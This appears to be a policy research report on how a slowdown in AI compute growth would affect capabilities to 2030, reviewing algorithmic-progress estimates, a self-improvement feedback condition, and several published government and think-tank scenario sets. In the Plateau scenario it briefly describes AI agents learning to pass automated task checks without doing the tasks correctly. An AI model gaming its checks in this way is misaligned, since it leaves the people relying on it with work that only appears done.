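We can't tell from the newest models how much slower compute growth would change AI, because outsiders don't know how much compute those models used. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes on tasks it must complete without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers' median forecast had been that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra beat that forecast by years, but it might have done so with far more compute, better algorithms or both.

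Fast progress has already weakened one of the model's main results, a four-year delay in AI reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach it in spring 2028, before most of the projected slowdown, so the delay has probably shrunk or disappeared. Delays to harder milestones, such as one-month tasks at 80% reliability, are still possible.

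### Would algorithms keep improving without more compute?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. Their estimates vary enormously:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay fixed.
- *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives about threefold for pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects similar figures, including a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.
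- Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training and better data, is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It tracks the models that match an earlier level of ability with the least compute.

The MIRI figure is the least relevant to a slowdown at the frontier. A developer can catch up cheaply by training a small model on a larger model's outputs, but someone must train the larger model first.

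The next table shows how much the gains would soften the two slowdowns under each estimate if they continued regardless of compute. The calculation divides the shortfall in compute by the yearly growth in effective compute, both on a logarithmic scale.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source | Years behind trend at end of 2030, late slowdown | Years behind, slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to compute growth | Whitfill and colleagues | 1.4 | 2.0 |
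| 1.6× | Gundlach | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 60× | MIRI | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The dispute changes the estimate for 2030 by about a year in the late slowdown and a year and a half with slower growth. It matters much more for later milestones. If algorithms improved threefold a year regardless of compute growth, the late slowdown would delay reaching the trend's 2030 level by 1.3 years instead of nearly five. The same lag in years can also mean a larger difference in ability when algorithms improve quickly, because each year then brings more progress.

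The best evidence that algorithms depend on compute comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known improvements one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in compute efficiency, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

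They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage widened as training compute grew, from about 8-fold at a low standard of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated an advantage of 352-fold at 2023 budgets. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, whose benefit also grows with scale, accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from developers getting more out of two old ones as their budgets rose. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without more compute.

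*Algorithmic progress in language models* had judged this effect negligible, but based on data from published models rather than experiments. Gundlach and colleagues have direct comparisons, but only for tiny models, and they had to extrapolate by about five orders of magnitude. They also did not test post-training or run their own experiments on data quality. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, and gains from better data may depend less on scale.

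Algorithmic progress might also depend less on compute during a slowdown than it has in the past. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger budgets. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to seek algorithms that suit a fixed budget, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible but untested at the frontier. A slowdown would probably reduce algorithmic progress without stopping it, and the outcome for 2030 likely falls between the first and third rows of the table.

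Forecasting tools often leave out how algorithmic gains vary with the scale of compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, multiplies compute by algorithmic gains to get a single quantity. Its documentation warns about this omission, which may make its simulations of a slowdown too optimistic.

### Could AI research speed itself up instead?

If AI systems did enough of the research, they could build better AI systems, which would find the next improvements faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up with no growth in compute or human staff. They derive the condition for this and check it against rough estimates, but warn that their model may be misspecified. Whitfill co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent, but the Cunningham paper drops the other's assumption that rules out this feedback loop.

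The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research:** how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. The researchers set this at about 1, since both have grown roughly threefold a year.
- **The effect of algorithms on ability:** about 6.5, measured in points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.
- **The effect of ability on research:** the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. This is the least certain of the three.

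With the first two values, the loop sustains itself if each point adds more than 15% to research effort (1 ÷ 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, so the researchers conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

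That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The next table multiplies the three numbers again using other values from the literature. It uses either the threefold or the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress, and either Anthropic's reported productivity gain or a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers.

| Strength of the loop (above 1 is self-sustaining) | Research 2× as productive | Research 4× as productive |
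|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 3× a year | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 10× a year | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination passes the threshold, and both of its inputs are probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The tenfold figure may include gains from larger training runs, and those gains would not continue if compute stopped growing.

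If the loop falls short of the threshold, AI progress still depends on compute growth. In the paper's simplest equations, a loop of strength 0.56 more than doubles the long-run effect of a change in compute growth on effective compute. Slower compute growth makes the AIs doing research less capable, so they find fewer improvements. Partial automation could therefore make AI progress both faster and more sensitive to a compute slowdown.

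The evidence on AI-driven research is growing but mixed. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

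In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had roughly stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) offers an explanation. Agents do well where they can test ideas quickly and cheaply, such as in writing better prompts. They do less well at improving pre-training, because finding out whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive.

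AI-driven research also uses a lot of compute. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could lead to a system that designs its own successor, but adds the condition "given enough compute".

Epoch AI's February essay leans against an explosive acceleration because of such bottlenecks, but gives about a 15% chance that algorithms improve by five orders of magnitude within a year. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Scenarios that run to 2030 should not rule it out either.

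### When compute growth decides the outcome

Compute growth matters most for abilities that the trend would deliver around 2029 or 2030. Companies have already committed to most of the growth in 2027 and to many of the buildings for 2028, so a slowdown would mainly affect later years. If algorithmic progress also depends on compute and the research loop stays weak, a slowdown could decide whether such an ability exists by 2030. For example, if reliable month-long work would arrive in 2030 on trend, a 1.4-year delay would push it past 2030.

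A slowdown would change little about the abilities expected by 2028, because most of the compute behind them is already on its way. If algorithms keep improving without more compute, later abilities would arrive a year or two later than otherwise. That delay may be very important to a government passing a law that expires in 2030, but not to one preparing for AI over twenty years.

The timing of a slowdown could matter more than its size. The research loop seems to strengthen as models improve, so compute that companies have already ordered might carry AI past the threshold before compute growth slows. A slowdown in 2029 would then come too late to prevent the acceleration, though it might still limit it. If compute growth slowed before AI reached the threshold, AI might stay below it for years.

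Making existing AI abilities cheaper to use depends much less on growing investment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year if investment stopped growing. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million after four years. Slower compute growth would still reduce total use, because a smaller compute stock can run fewer copies at once.

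Several kinds of evidence could distinguish these cases before 2030. The most useful would be training compute figures for models released since 2024, which Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish. Without those figures, nobody can say how much of the recent progress came from algorithms.

Comparing companies would also help test the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If ability follows compute, Anthropic's horizons should lengthen about a quarter faster, provided both companies devote a steady share of spending to R&D. If a developer's horizons kept lengthening at the same pace after its R&D compute levelled off, that would be strong evidence against the model.

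Larger experiments could test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. They would need to repeat the comparison of old and new designs with thousands of times more compute, and include post-training and data.

The main measure of the research loop is how much each new model adds to research effort, ideally estimated from trials that randomly assign researchers to different models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other measures: how much of each improvement carries over to the next model, how long a development cycle takes, and how quickly further progress gets harder. It also warns that rapid progress can occur without a self-amplifying loop, and that a loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. A year of unusually fast progress would therefore not prove that AI no longer needs more compute.

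## How have published AI scenarios handled compute growth?

Several organisations have published AI scenarios since 2025 that run to about 2030. Their writers all had to decide what happens to compute, usually without good evidence on how closely AI's abilities depend on it. They could treat it in four ways:

- Fixed background: every scenario has the same compute path, which the writers forecast or take for granted.
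- Conditional assumption: the scenarios share a compute path, but the writers state it openly and say when they would drop it.
- Ingredient of a capability axis: the scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, and compute is one possible reason among several, such as data and algorithms.
- Separate branch: the scenarios differ in compute growth itself, so a reader can compare a future where it continues with one where it slows.

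No set discussed below made compute a separate branch. Some combine two of the other treatments.

### The UK government's scenarios

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) is meant to give UK government departments a shared set of AI futures to plan from. Its five scenarios combine six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. Compute is one of eight topics under capability, alongside others such as data, algorithmic efficiency and the automation of AI research.

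| Scenario | Capability score | What happens to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Compute constraints help to slow AI progress after 2028 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | Conflict disrupts supply, and AI progress slows after 2028 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | AI progress continues, but demand outruns data centres and power grids |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | Supply grows and AI becomes cheaper to run, though the UK's own supply lags |
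| Take-Off | 5 | Developers keep scaling up, with some compute limits on adoption |

In Slow Burn, GO-Science attributes slow AI progress to limited compute, the limits of current model designs and a shortage of good data for specialised work. It doesn't say how much each contributes, or what limits compute. The sharp fall in AI share prices in 2028 would be an obvious cause, but GO-Science describes it under distribution and model access and never connects it to the supply of chips. After the fall, developers give more attention to industrial buildout, which suggests they are still adding capacity.

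In Open Frontier, export controls and conflict in East Asia reduce the supply of compute, which slows AI progress. The shortage also pushes businesses towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they need less compute. The leading developers lose value as customers switch.

Both slowdowns begin after 2028, which fits the evidence that companies have already committed to most of the growth before then. But a conflict could also interrupt growth before 2028. GO-Science notes that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, and existing orders won't help if factories there can't deliver. Open Frontier's slowdown could therefore start earlier than it does in the scenario.

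Compute also runs short in Augmented Growth, even though AI keeps improving quickly. Businesses adopt AI faster than the industry can build data centres and power lines, so they have to choose where to use it. This shortage is one reason people keep their jobs. Far more people lose their jobs in Transformation Economy, which has the same score for AI capability. The compute shortage therefore explains part of the difference between the two scenarios, along with social and legal limits.

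GO-Science states its assumptions about growth in an annex. In scenarios with more adoption and displacement, global investment in compute accelerates and the total computing power of the world's AI chips keeps growing exponentially. Pre-training efficiency also keeps improving at its historical rate, and AI becomes much cheaper than employing a person for the same work. GO-Science calls these conditions "highly uncertain" and recommends more modelling and tracking of the trends.

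This is the closest any of the sets comes to a conditional assumption, but it is incomplete. It gives no growth rate, and "exponential" covers both the recent 2.6-fold a year and a rate as low as 1.3-fold, at which the stock would only triple in four years. GO-Science also doesn't list the scenarios to which the assumption applies. Transformation Economy and Take-Off clearly qualify, but Augmented Growth is unclear because it has high adoption and little displacement. GO-Science also gives no threshold at which a planner should conclude that the assumption has failed.

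GO-Science cites evidence on both sides, including the growth of training compute on one and Epoch AI's argument about lead times and the work of Whitfill and colleagues on the other. One of its figures looks out of date. It reports that the performance of leading clusters doubles every ten months and that, on this trend, clusters could be up to 20 times more powerful than today's by 2028. But the trend gives only about an eightfold increase from June 2026 to the end of 2028. A 20-fold increase by then would need a starting point around the middle of 2025.

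### What changed after 2023

The June scenarios replaced *AI 2030 Scenarios*, which GO-Science made in 2023 and published in April 2025. The earlier set placed constraints under an uncertainty called "Ownership, access, and constraints", which covered who controls AI systems and what limits their availability. For the new set, GO-Science moved constraints to the capability uncertainty because they had "a more direct correlation" with it. This was one of several small changes that followed peer review.

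Both places make sense, because a compute shortage can limit who gets to use AI as well as how good it becomes. The move gives more weight to how good AI becomes, and evidence that time horizons rise with training compute supports that change.

It also ties slow compute growth to slow AI progress. The description of the bottom of the capability axis now begins with constraints slowing progress, so a future where compute growth slows but better algorithms keep AI improving has no obvious score. The older framework could represent something similar because it put capability and constraints on different axes. One of its scenarios, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, scored 5 for capability and 1 for access.

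Slow progress is also more prominent than in the 2023 set, where only AI Disappoints scored 1 for capability and the next lowest score was 3. Two of the five scenarios now have slow progress, although compute grew very fast between the two sets. Slow Burn succeeds AI Disappoints. Open Frontier grew out of AI "Wild West", also from the 2023 set, and GO-Science cut its capability score from 3 to 1 to make it a slowdown. GO-Science explains what it changed in each scenario but not why it wanted a second slowdown.

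The two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, show what a slow future might look like but don't isolate the effect of compute. They also differ in security, adoption and access to AI, and neither is paired with an otherwise identical scenario in which compute growth continues.

### The health department's three scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the GO-Science scenarios to test its own plans, an exercise GO-Science describes as a case study. The department kept the framework but fixed high AI capability as its baseline. It reasoned that the strategic question for health and social care was how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI and capture its value, not whether such AI would exist.

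The department then reinterpreted the other uncertainties. For example, it took access to mean the infrastructure needed to deploy AI widely and the resulting dependence on suppliers. It took global cooperation to include whether the UK builds or buys its AI. The department chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, extended each further into the future, and compared their effects on patients, staff and the health and care systems. It tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry.

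The scenarios it left out, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, are the two in which compute constraints slow AI progress. Leaving them out in effect fixed compute growth for the whole exercise, although GO-Science had called that assumption highly uncertain. The department seems to have been thinking about capability rather than compute.

The department's reason makes some sense for a health service deciding how to use AI that already exists or soon will. It is weaker for the scenarios the department chose. In two of them AI can do most remote work by 2030, and in Take-Off it outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. A slowdown is most likely to delay abilities expected around 2030.

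The department explained why advanced AI would put the most pressure on the health system. That makes advanced AI relevant to its decisions, but doesn't show that slower progress is unlikely. The interviews did cover whether the three scenarios were credible and complete, but the department had already removed the slower futures by then.

### Four speeds of AI progress

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a similar exercise for other governments. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four classes of scenario, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, but gives no probabilities for them. The nine experts interviewed for it mostly expected an outcome between "slows" and "continues" but considered a wide range plausible.

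The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives much the same range for 2030 as the OECD paper, from a plateau to dramatic acceleration. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the review's writing team contributed to the OECD paper and Bengio was one of the nine experts.

Compute is a possible cause in each of the OECD's classes, but only one of several:

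| Class | What could happen to compute | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Developers can't keep scaling, or investment drops sharply | Larger models stop bringing gains; no major new ideas |
| Progress slows | Investors see lower returns; energy or infrastructure runs short | Current methods mature; training in reasoning helps less than hoped |
| Progress continues | Growth stays on trend, with no substantial limit before 2030 | Algorithms keep improving as fast as before |
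| Progress accelerates | Developers keep scaling | Breakthroughs; AI helps to develop AI |

Each class of scenarios lists several possible causes, so "progress slows" could still come true if one of its explanations turned out to be wrong. But this also leaves the compute path open. Hobbs and colleagues say that technical limits could stall AI progress while investment stays high. That could mean many more data centres, whereas a stall caused by an investment crash could mean very few. A government worried about jobs might not need to know which cause applied, but one planning its electricity supply would.

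The paper's eight variants, two for each class, differ in what AI can do. In one, AI has a poor memory, and in another it can handle only digital work. None is meant to show a different compute path.

Hobbs and colleagues present their evidence about compute in an annex on inputs. They rely mainly on Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study and accept its conclusion that the trend could continue to 2030. They add that growth depends on investors seeing returns, which may not come, and they leave open whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute.

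Some of this evidence is already out of date. To show how heavily companies were investing, they cite a projection that the five biggest American spenders would put a combined $736 billion into capex over 2025 and 2026, but four companies now plan to spend about $700 billion in 2026 alone. Their figures for reinforcement learning are also inconsistent. They say the compute used for reasoning training grows tenfold a year, but their example, OpenAI's step from o1 to o3, was a tenfold increase in four months.

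Another annex turns the four classes into numbers, and these do not depend on compute at all. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate time horizons, starting from 137 minutes for software tasks at 50% success and one doubling every seven months:

- If progress stalls, the horizon only doubles once more, to about four hours.
- If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and the horizon reaches about two days by mid-2030.
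- If it continues, doublings stay at seven months, and the horizon reaches 24 days.
- If it accelerates, each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, and the horizon passes a month, where the extrapolation stops.

They describe the 10% figure as relatively arbitrary. They give no derivation for the 30% figure either, so readers can't tell what compute growth would produce the "slows" curve. Whitfill and colleagues had already published a model linking the two, which could have replaced the arbitrary rates, though its assumptions are contestable.

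Time horizons are already ahead of these curves. On the "continues" path, the software horizon would reach 16 hours in about spring 2027, roughly a year after Claude Mythos Preview reached it. The four-hour ceiling for stalled progress is out of date, although AI could still stall at a higher level. This is little evidence about whether the compute assumptions were right, because developers don't publish how much compute their newest models used.

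### One forecast of the world's compute

Some scenario writers forecast compute first and build the story on that forecast. The best-known example is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the group estimated that AI compute worldwide would reach 435 GW by 2030. This estimate did not depend on the group's predictions about AI progress, so compute is fixed background that the story's events do not change.

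The forecast that accompanies Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI economy, starts from the same work but assumes slower growth. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026 and around 370 GW by 2031. Growth falls from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold at the end of the period because of a supply shortage, mainly of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

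Europe 2031 checks the total against the number of those machines. It assumes about 700 of them by 2031, enough in theory to make chips drawing 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. Other parts of the supply chain will limit output, and many of the machines make chips for phones and other products. If half the capacity went to AI, the machines could make AI chips drawing 390 to 430 GW, slightly more than the forecast needs.

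Europe 2031 says its lower estimate of compute growth is in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027. If so, the group came to expect slower growth within about a year and a half of publishing that scenario. The revision may well be right, but it is hard to call compute growth predetermined when a forecast of it needed revising so soon.

The gigawatt figures make the slowdown look more severe than it is, because chips do more computation per watt every year. Epoch AI's 2024 study projected a fourfold improvement by 2030, or about 1.26-fold a year. At that rate, Europe 2031's path would multiply the world's compute stock by roughly 11 to 14 between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, depending on whether "by 2031" means the start or the end of that year. Over the same period, recent growth of 2.6-fold a year would multiply the stock by 46, and Morgan Stanley's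 spending forecast would multiply it by about 11.

Europe 2031's baseline scenario has about as much compute in 2030 as a scenario in which investors sharply slow their spending. Two scenario sets could both describe compute growth as "continuing" and still differ by a factor of three or four in the compute they assume for 2030, which is a good reason to publish the assumed growth path along with the label.

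Europe 2031 has two stories, a default and an epilogue in which Europe changes course, but they share one global path. Only the regional shares differ:

| Share of the world's AI compute in 2031 | Default | Epilogue |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | about 5% | 15% |
| United States | just under 70% | about 9 points lower |
| China | about 15% | about 1.5 points lower |
| Everywhere else | about 11% | slightly lower |

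Europe 2031 argues that Europe's choices would hardly change total compute, since chip suppliers are already near full capacity and will sell the same number of chips wherever buyers put them. Most of Europe's extra capacity would arrive in 2030 and 2031 because large data centres take years to build.

This is a good reason for holding the total fixed when the question is about Europe's share, and Europe 2031 gives more numerical support for its path than any of the other sets. But that support all concerns supply. The argument that suppliers will sell everything they make depends on continued demand, and the forecast has no version in which demand falls short. The banks' forecasts of flatter spending from 2028 suggest that demand could become a tighter limit than supply.

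### A plateau before compute runs out

The scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, reverse the usual order of events. CFG's *The future of AI* builds five futures from two main questions: whether automated research speeds up AI progress or progress levels off, and whether one actor or many control advanced AI. Compute is not one of these questions, but it has an important part in the Plateau scenario.

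In Plateau, AI reaches a ceiling despite huge increases in compute. Developers have used up the good data on the internet, and synthetic data is expensive and doesn't help enough. They train AI agents with software that checks whether a task was done correctly, but the agents learn to pass the checks without doing the tasks correctly. Skill at one kind of task also doesn't carry over to others.

In one scenario, the largest public models have used well over 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, because companies paid for the data centres before the economy weakened. Compute growth then slows as disappointing products, trade tension and economic uncertainty drive investors away, and companies stop training ever-larger models. In 2027, one fictional developer makes a last attempt with five times more compute than any earlier public model. In one ending, the gains are modest, AI shares crash and the remaining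 enthusiasm disappears. In the other, the system works much better and enthusiasm returns.

The sequence is plausible, and CFG sensibly accounts for commitments by having the data centres arrive after the mood has changed. It also shows why a planner can't assume that slow AI progress begins with a compute shortage. If returns disappoint first, compute may keep growing for a year or two while AI's abilities level off.

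Another CFG scenario, Big AI, assumes the opposite, that access to compute is the main factor in what AI can do. The two scenarios therefore differ on how much developers gain from extra compute, which is a separate uncertainty from how much compute there will be. A set of scenarios that varies only the amount of compute would leave this uncertainty out.

CFG argues for its technical ceiling in some detail, but the dates in Plateau already look wrong. In the story, progress has flattened and investment has dried up by late 2026, whereas actual time horizons and capex have kept rising this year. A plateau could still come later, after the data centres now under construction have opened.

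### How the sets compare

The slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues, which is not part of these scenario sets, comes closest to a separate branch. It varies compute while holding much else constant, so it shows the effect of compute more clearly than any of the scenarios do. But it is a calculation and doesn't describe how governments, companies or workers would respond.

None of the scenario writers explains why they chose one treatment of compute over another. Europe 2031 comes closest, by arguing that European policy would not change the global total. GO-Science is the most open about its assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues review the most evidence but make the least use of it, since their numerical curves do not depend on compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast rather than a scenario set, defends continued growth at greater length than any of them.

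| Scenario set | Compute path | Treatment | Does growth slow in any scenario? | How far the choice was argued for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, June 2026 | Constraints after 2028 in the slower scenarios; exponential growth where adoption and displacement are high; no rates | Ingredient of capability, plus a partly conditional assumption | Probably, in two of five | Open about the uncertainty, with evidence on both sides; no threshold for dropping the assumption |
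| Health department's adaptation | Taken over from three faster scenarios | Fixed background in effect | No, though demand outruns supply in one | Argued from relevance to health policy, not from evidence about compute |
| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | Trend growth feasible to 2030; most classes allow several paths | Ingredient of capability | Possibly, in two of four | Long review of evidence, not connected to the numerical curves |
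| AI 2027 | 435 GW by 2030 | Fixed background | No slower alternative to the one forecast | Has its own forecast, which its makers reportedly now consider too high |
| Europe 2031 | About 30 GW in early 2026 to 370 GW by 2031 | Fixed background; only regional shares vary | Yes, equally in both stories | Well supported on supply, little on demand |
| CFG | In Plateau, over 10^27 FLOP per run by mid-2026, then little growth | Ingredient of capability, mostly as a result of slow progress | Yes, in Plateau | Detailed case for a technical ceiling; dates already overtaken |

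## What goes wrong when every scenario assumes the same compute growth?

Three of the six scenario sets use the same compute path in every story. Testing a plan against one of these sets doesn't show how the plan would fare on a different path, however many stories the set contains.

A hypothetical government is deciding whether to approve new gas power stations for the data centres it expects by 2030. Its planners write four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether a few firms or many control AI, and whether the public trusts it. In all four, the world's compute stock grows 2.6-fold a year and there is enough demand for the power stations, so the planners report that the plan is robust. If spending instead follows Morgan Stanley's forecast, the world will have about a quarter of that compute at the end of 2030, and data centres will need about a quarter of the power. Some of the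 stations will be idle, and electricity customers may have to pay for them.

Because all four scenarios assume the same compute growth, together they give the planners only one test of the power stations. This is easy to miss because readers judge the range of a set of scenarios by how different the stories feel, and stories about trust and market power can seem very different. A fifth scenario about a war or an election, with the same compute growth, would make the set look more varied without testing the power stations any harder.

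Shell's planners made a similar mistake in 1971. Wack records that in all four of their scenarios, the producing countries raised their tax at the 1975 renegotiation of the Teheran agreement, but the embargo came in 1973. The shared date did little harm because Shell's managers had already found the scenarios useless.

### How much probability one path leaves out

If a trend has a 10% chance of breaking each year, where a break means a lasting slowdown, its chance of continuing unbroken for four years is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If every scenario for the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 assumes the trend continues, the set leaves out outcomes with a combined probability of about one third.

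| Chance of a break each year | Trend survives two years | Trend survives four years | Left out over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 92% | 8% |
| 5% | 90% | 81% | 19% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 34% |
| 20% | 64% | 41% | 59% |

If the set has five equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of about 13%. The future they leave out has a probability of 34%, more than any two of them combined. A planner who wants to leave out no more than 10% of the probability can use such a set only if the yearly risk is 2.6% or less.

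The 10% is only an illustration, but the track record allows a rough check. Training compute grew at about its usual pace from 2010 to 2025. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates probabilities from the track record alone, gives an 80% chance (16 ÷ 20) that a 15-year trend will last four more years. Scenarios that all assume the trend continues would therefore leave out a 20% chance that it doesn't. The estimate also doesn't account for limits on run length, chip share and spending, which are likely to tighten before 2030.

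The risk of a break in the trend is also unlikely to be the same each year, because companies have already committed to most of 2027's growth. If the chance of a break were 2% in 2027, 5% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 20% in 2030, the trend would have a 63% chance of lasting through 2030. Existing commitments make it quite safe to assume a single path in a scenario that ends in 2028, but much less so in one that ends in 2030.

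### Electricity demand after 1973

American electricity demand grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the 1984 study *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*. In the early 1970s most utilities forecast demand by extending the trend line, without allowing for prices or economic growth. Demand doubles in a decade at 7.1% a year but rises by 29% at 2.6%. A utility that built for the old trend would have ended the decade with about 50% more capacity than it needed.

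Many utilities began doing this. They cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, after spending almost $10 billion at 26 of the sites. Even so, their spare capacity at peak demand rose from about 21% in 1973 to about 33% in 1982. Bad forecasts were only part of the reason for the cancellations, because the cost of building a nuclear plant had also risen more than fivefold after inflation and utilities were finding it harder to borrow.

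Investors and customers had relied on the forecasts too. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes the Washington Public Power Supply System, which began building five nuclear plants because demand in the Pacific Northwest had grown 7% a year for 20 years. It completed only one. In July 1983 it announced it could not pay $2.25 billion of bonds, which then lost nearly 90% of their value. Some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished reactors through their electricity bills.

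A wide range of forecasts can hide a shared assumption, as forecasts of total American energy use in 2000 show. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared dozens of these forecasts from the 1970s with actual use, which was at the very bottom of their range.

| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | Method | Exajoules | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last official forecast before the 1973 embargo | Trend, 3.6% a year | 201 | 95% |
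| The same forecast, revised in 1975 | Trend, adjusted for prices and policy | 172 | 67% |
| Economists' forecast, 1979 | Statistical model of the economy | 168 | 63% |
| *Resources in America's Future*, 1963 | Trends, economics and engineering | 141 | 37% |
| Actual use | | 103 | |

The 1979 forecasters assumed roughly the right energy prices for 2000 and still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Craig and colleagues explain that forecasters did not foresee how much more efficiently the economy could use energy in response to the oil shocks. A planner who tested a power station against all of these forecasts would have found that the country needed it under all four methods.

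Some forecasters did better by looking at what made up demand. By the late 1970s nearly every home in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so the California Energy Commission reasoned that this source of growth was almost used up and correctly predicted that electricity demand would slow. The argument that training runs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips has the same form.

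Most forecasters were slow to accept that growth in electricity demand had slowed. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, charts the ten-year forecasts that utilities gave to the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). The 1977 forecast was for growth of 5.7% a year, and this fell to 4.0% in the 1980 forecast, 2.8% in 1983 and 2.1% in 1987. Utilities at first took the slowdown for an anomaly, and they cut their forecast almost every year for a decade. Scenario writers may soon have the same difficulty accepting slower growth in AI chip sales.

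American utilities are again planning for rapid growth in electricity demand, this time because of data centres. Forecasters in Texas expect the state's demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035. But a request for power does not always lead to a data centre. When AEP Ohio, a utility, introduced stricter requirements for data centres in 2025, the requests in its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW.

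### Internet traffic and unused fibre

In the late 1990s, many people believed that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks had roughly doubled each year since 1997. Traffic had grown about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, but growth then returned to its earlier rate. Over the four years from the end of 1996, traffic would grow 16-fold if it doubled every year and about 25,000-fold if it doubled every 100 days.

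People could have caught the mistake with simple arithmetic. Six years of doubling every three months, up to the end of 2000, would have multiplied traffic nearly 17 million times. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million users would then have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

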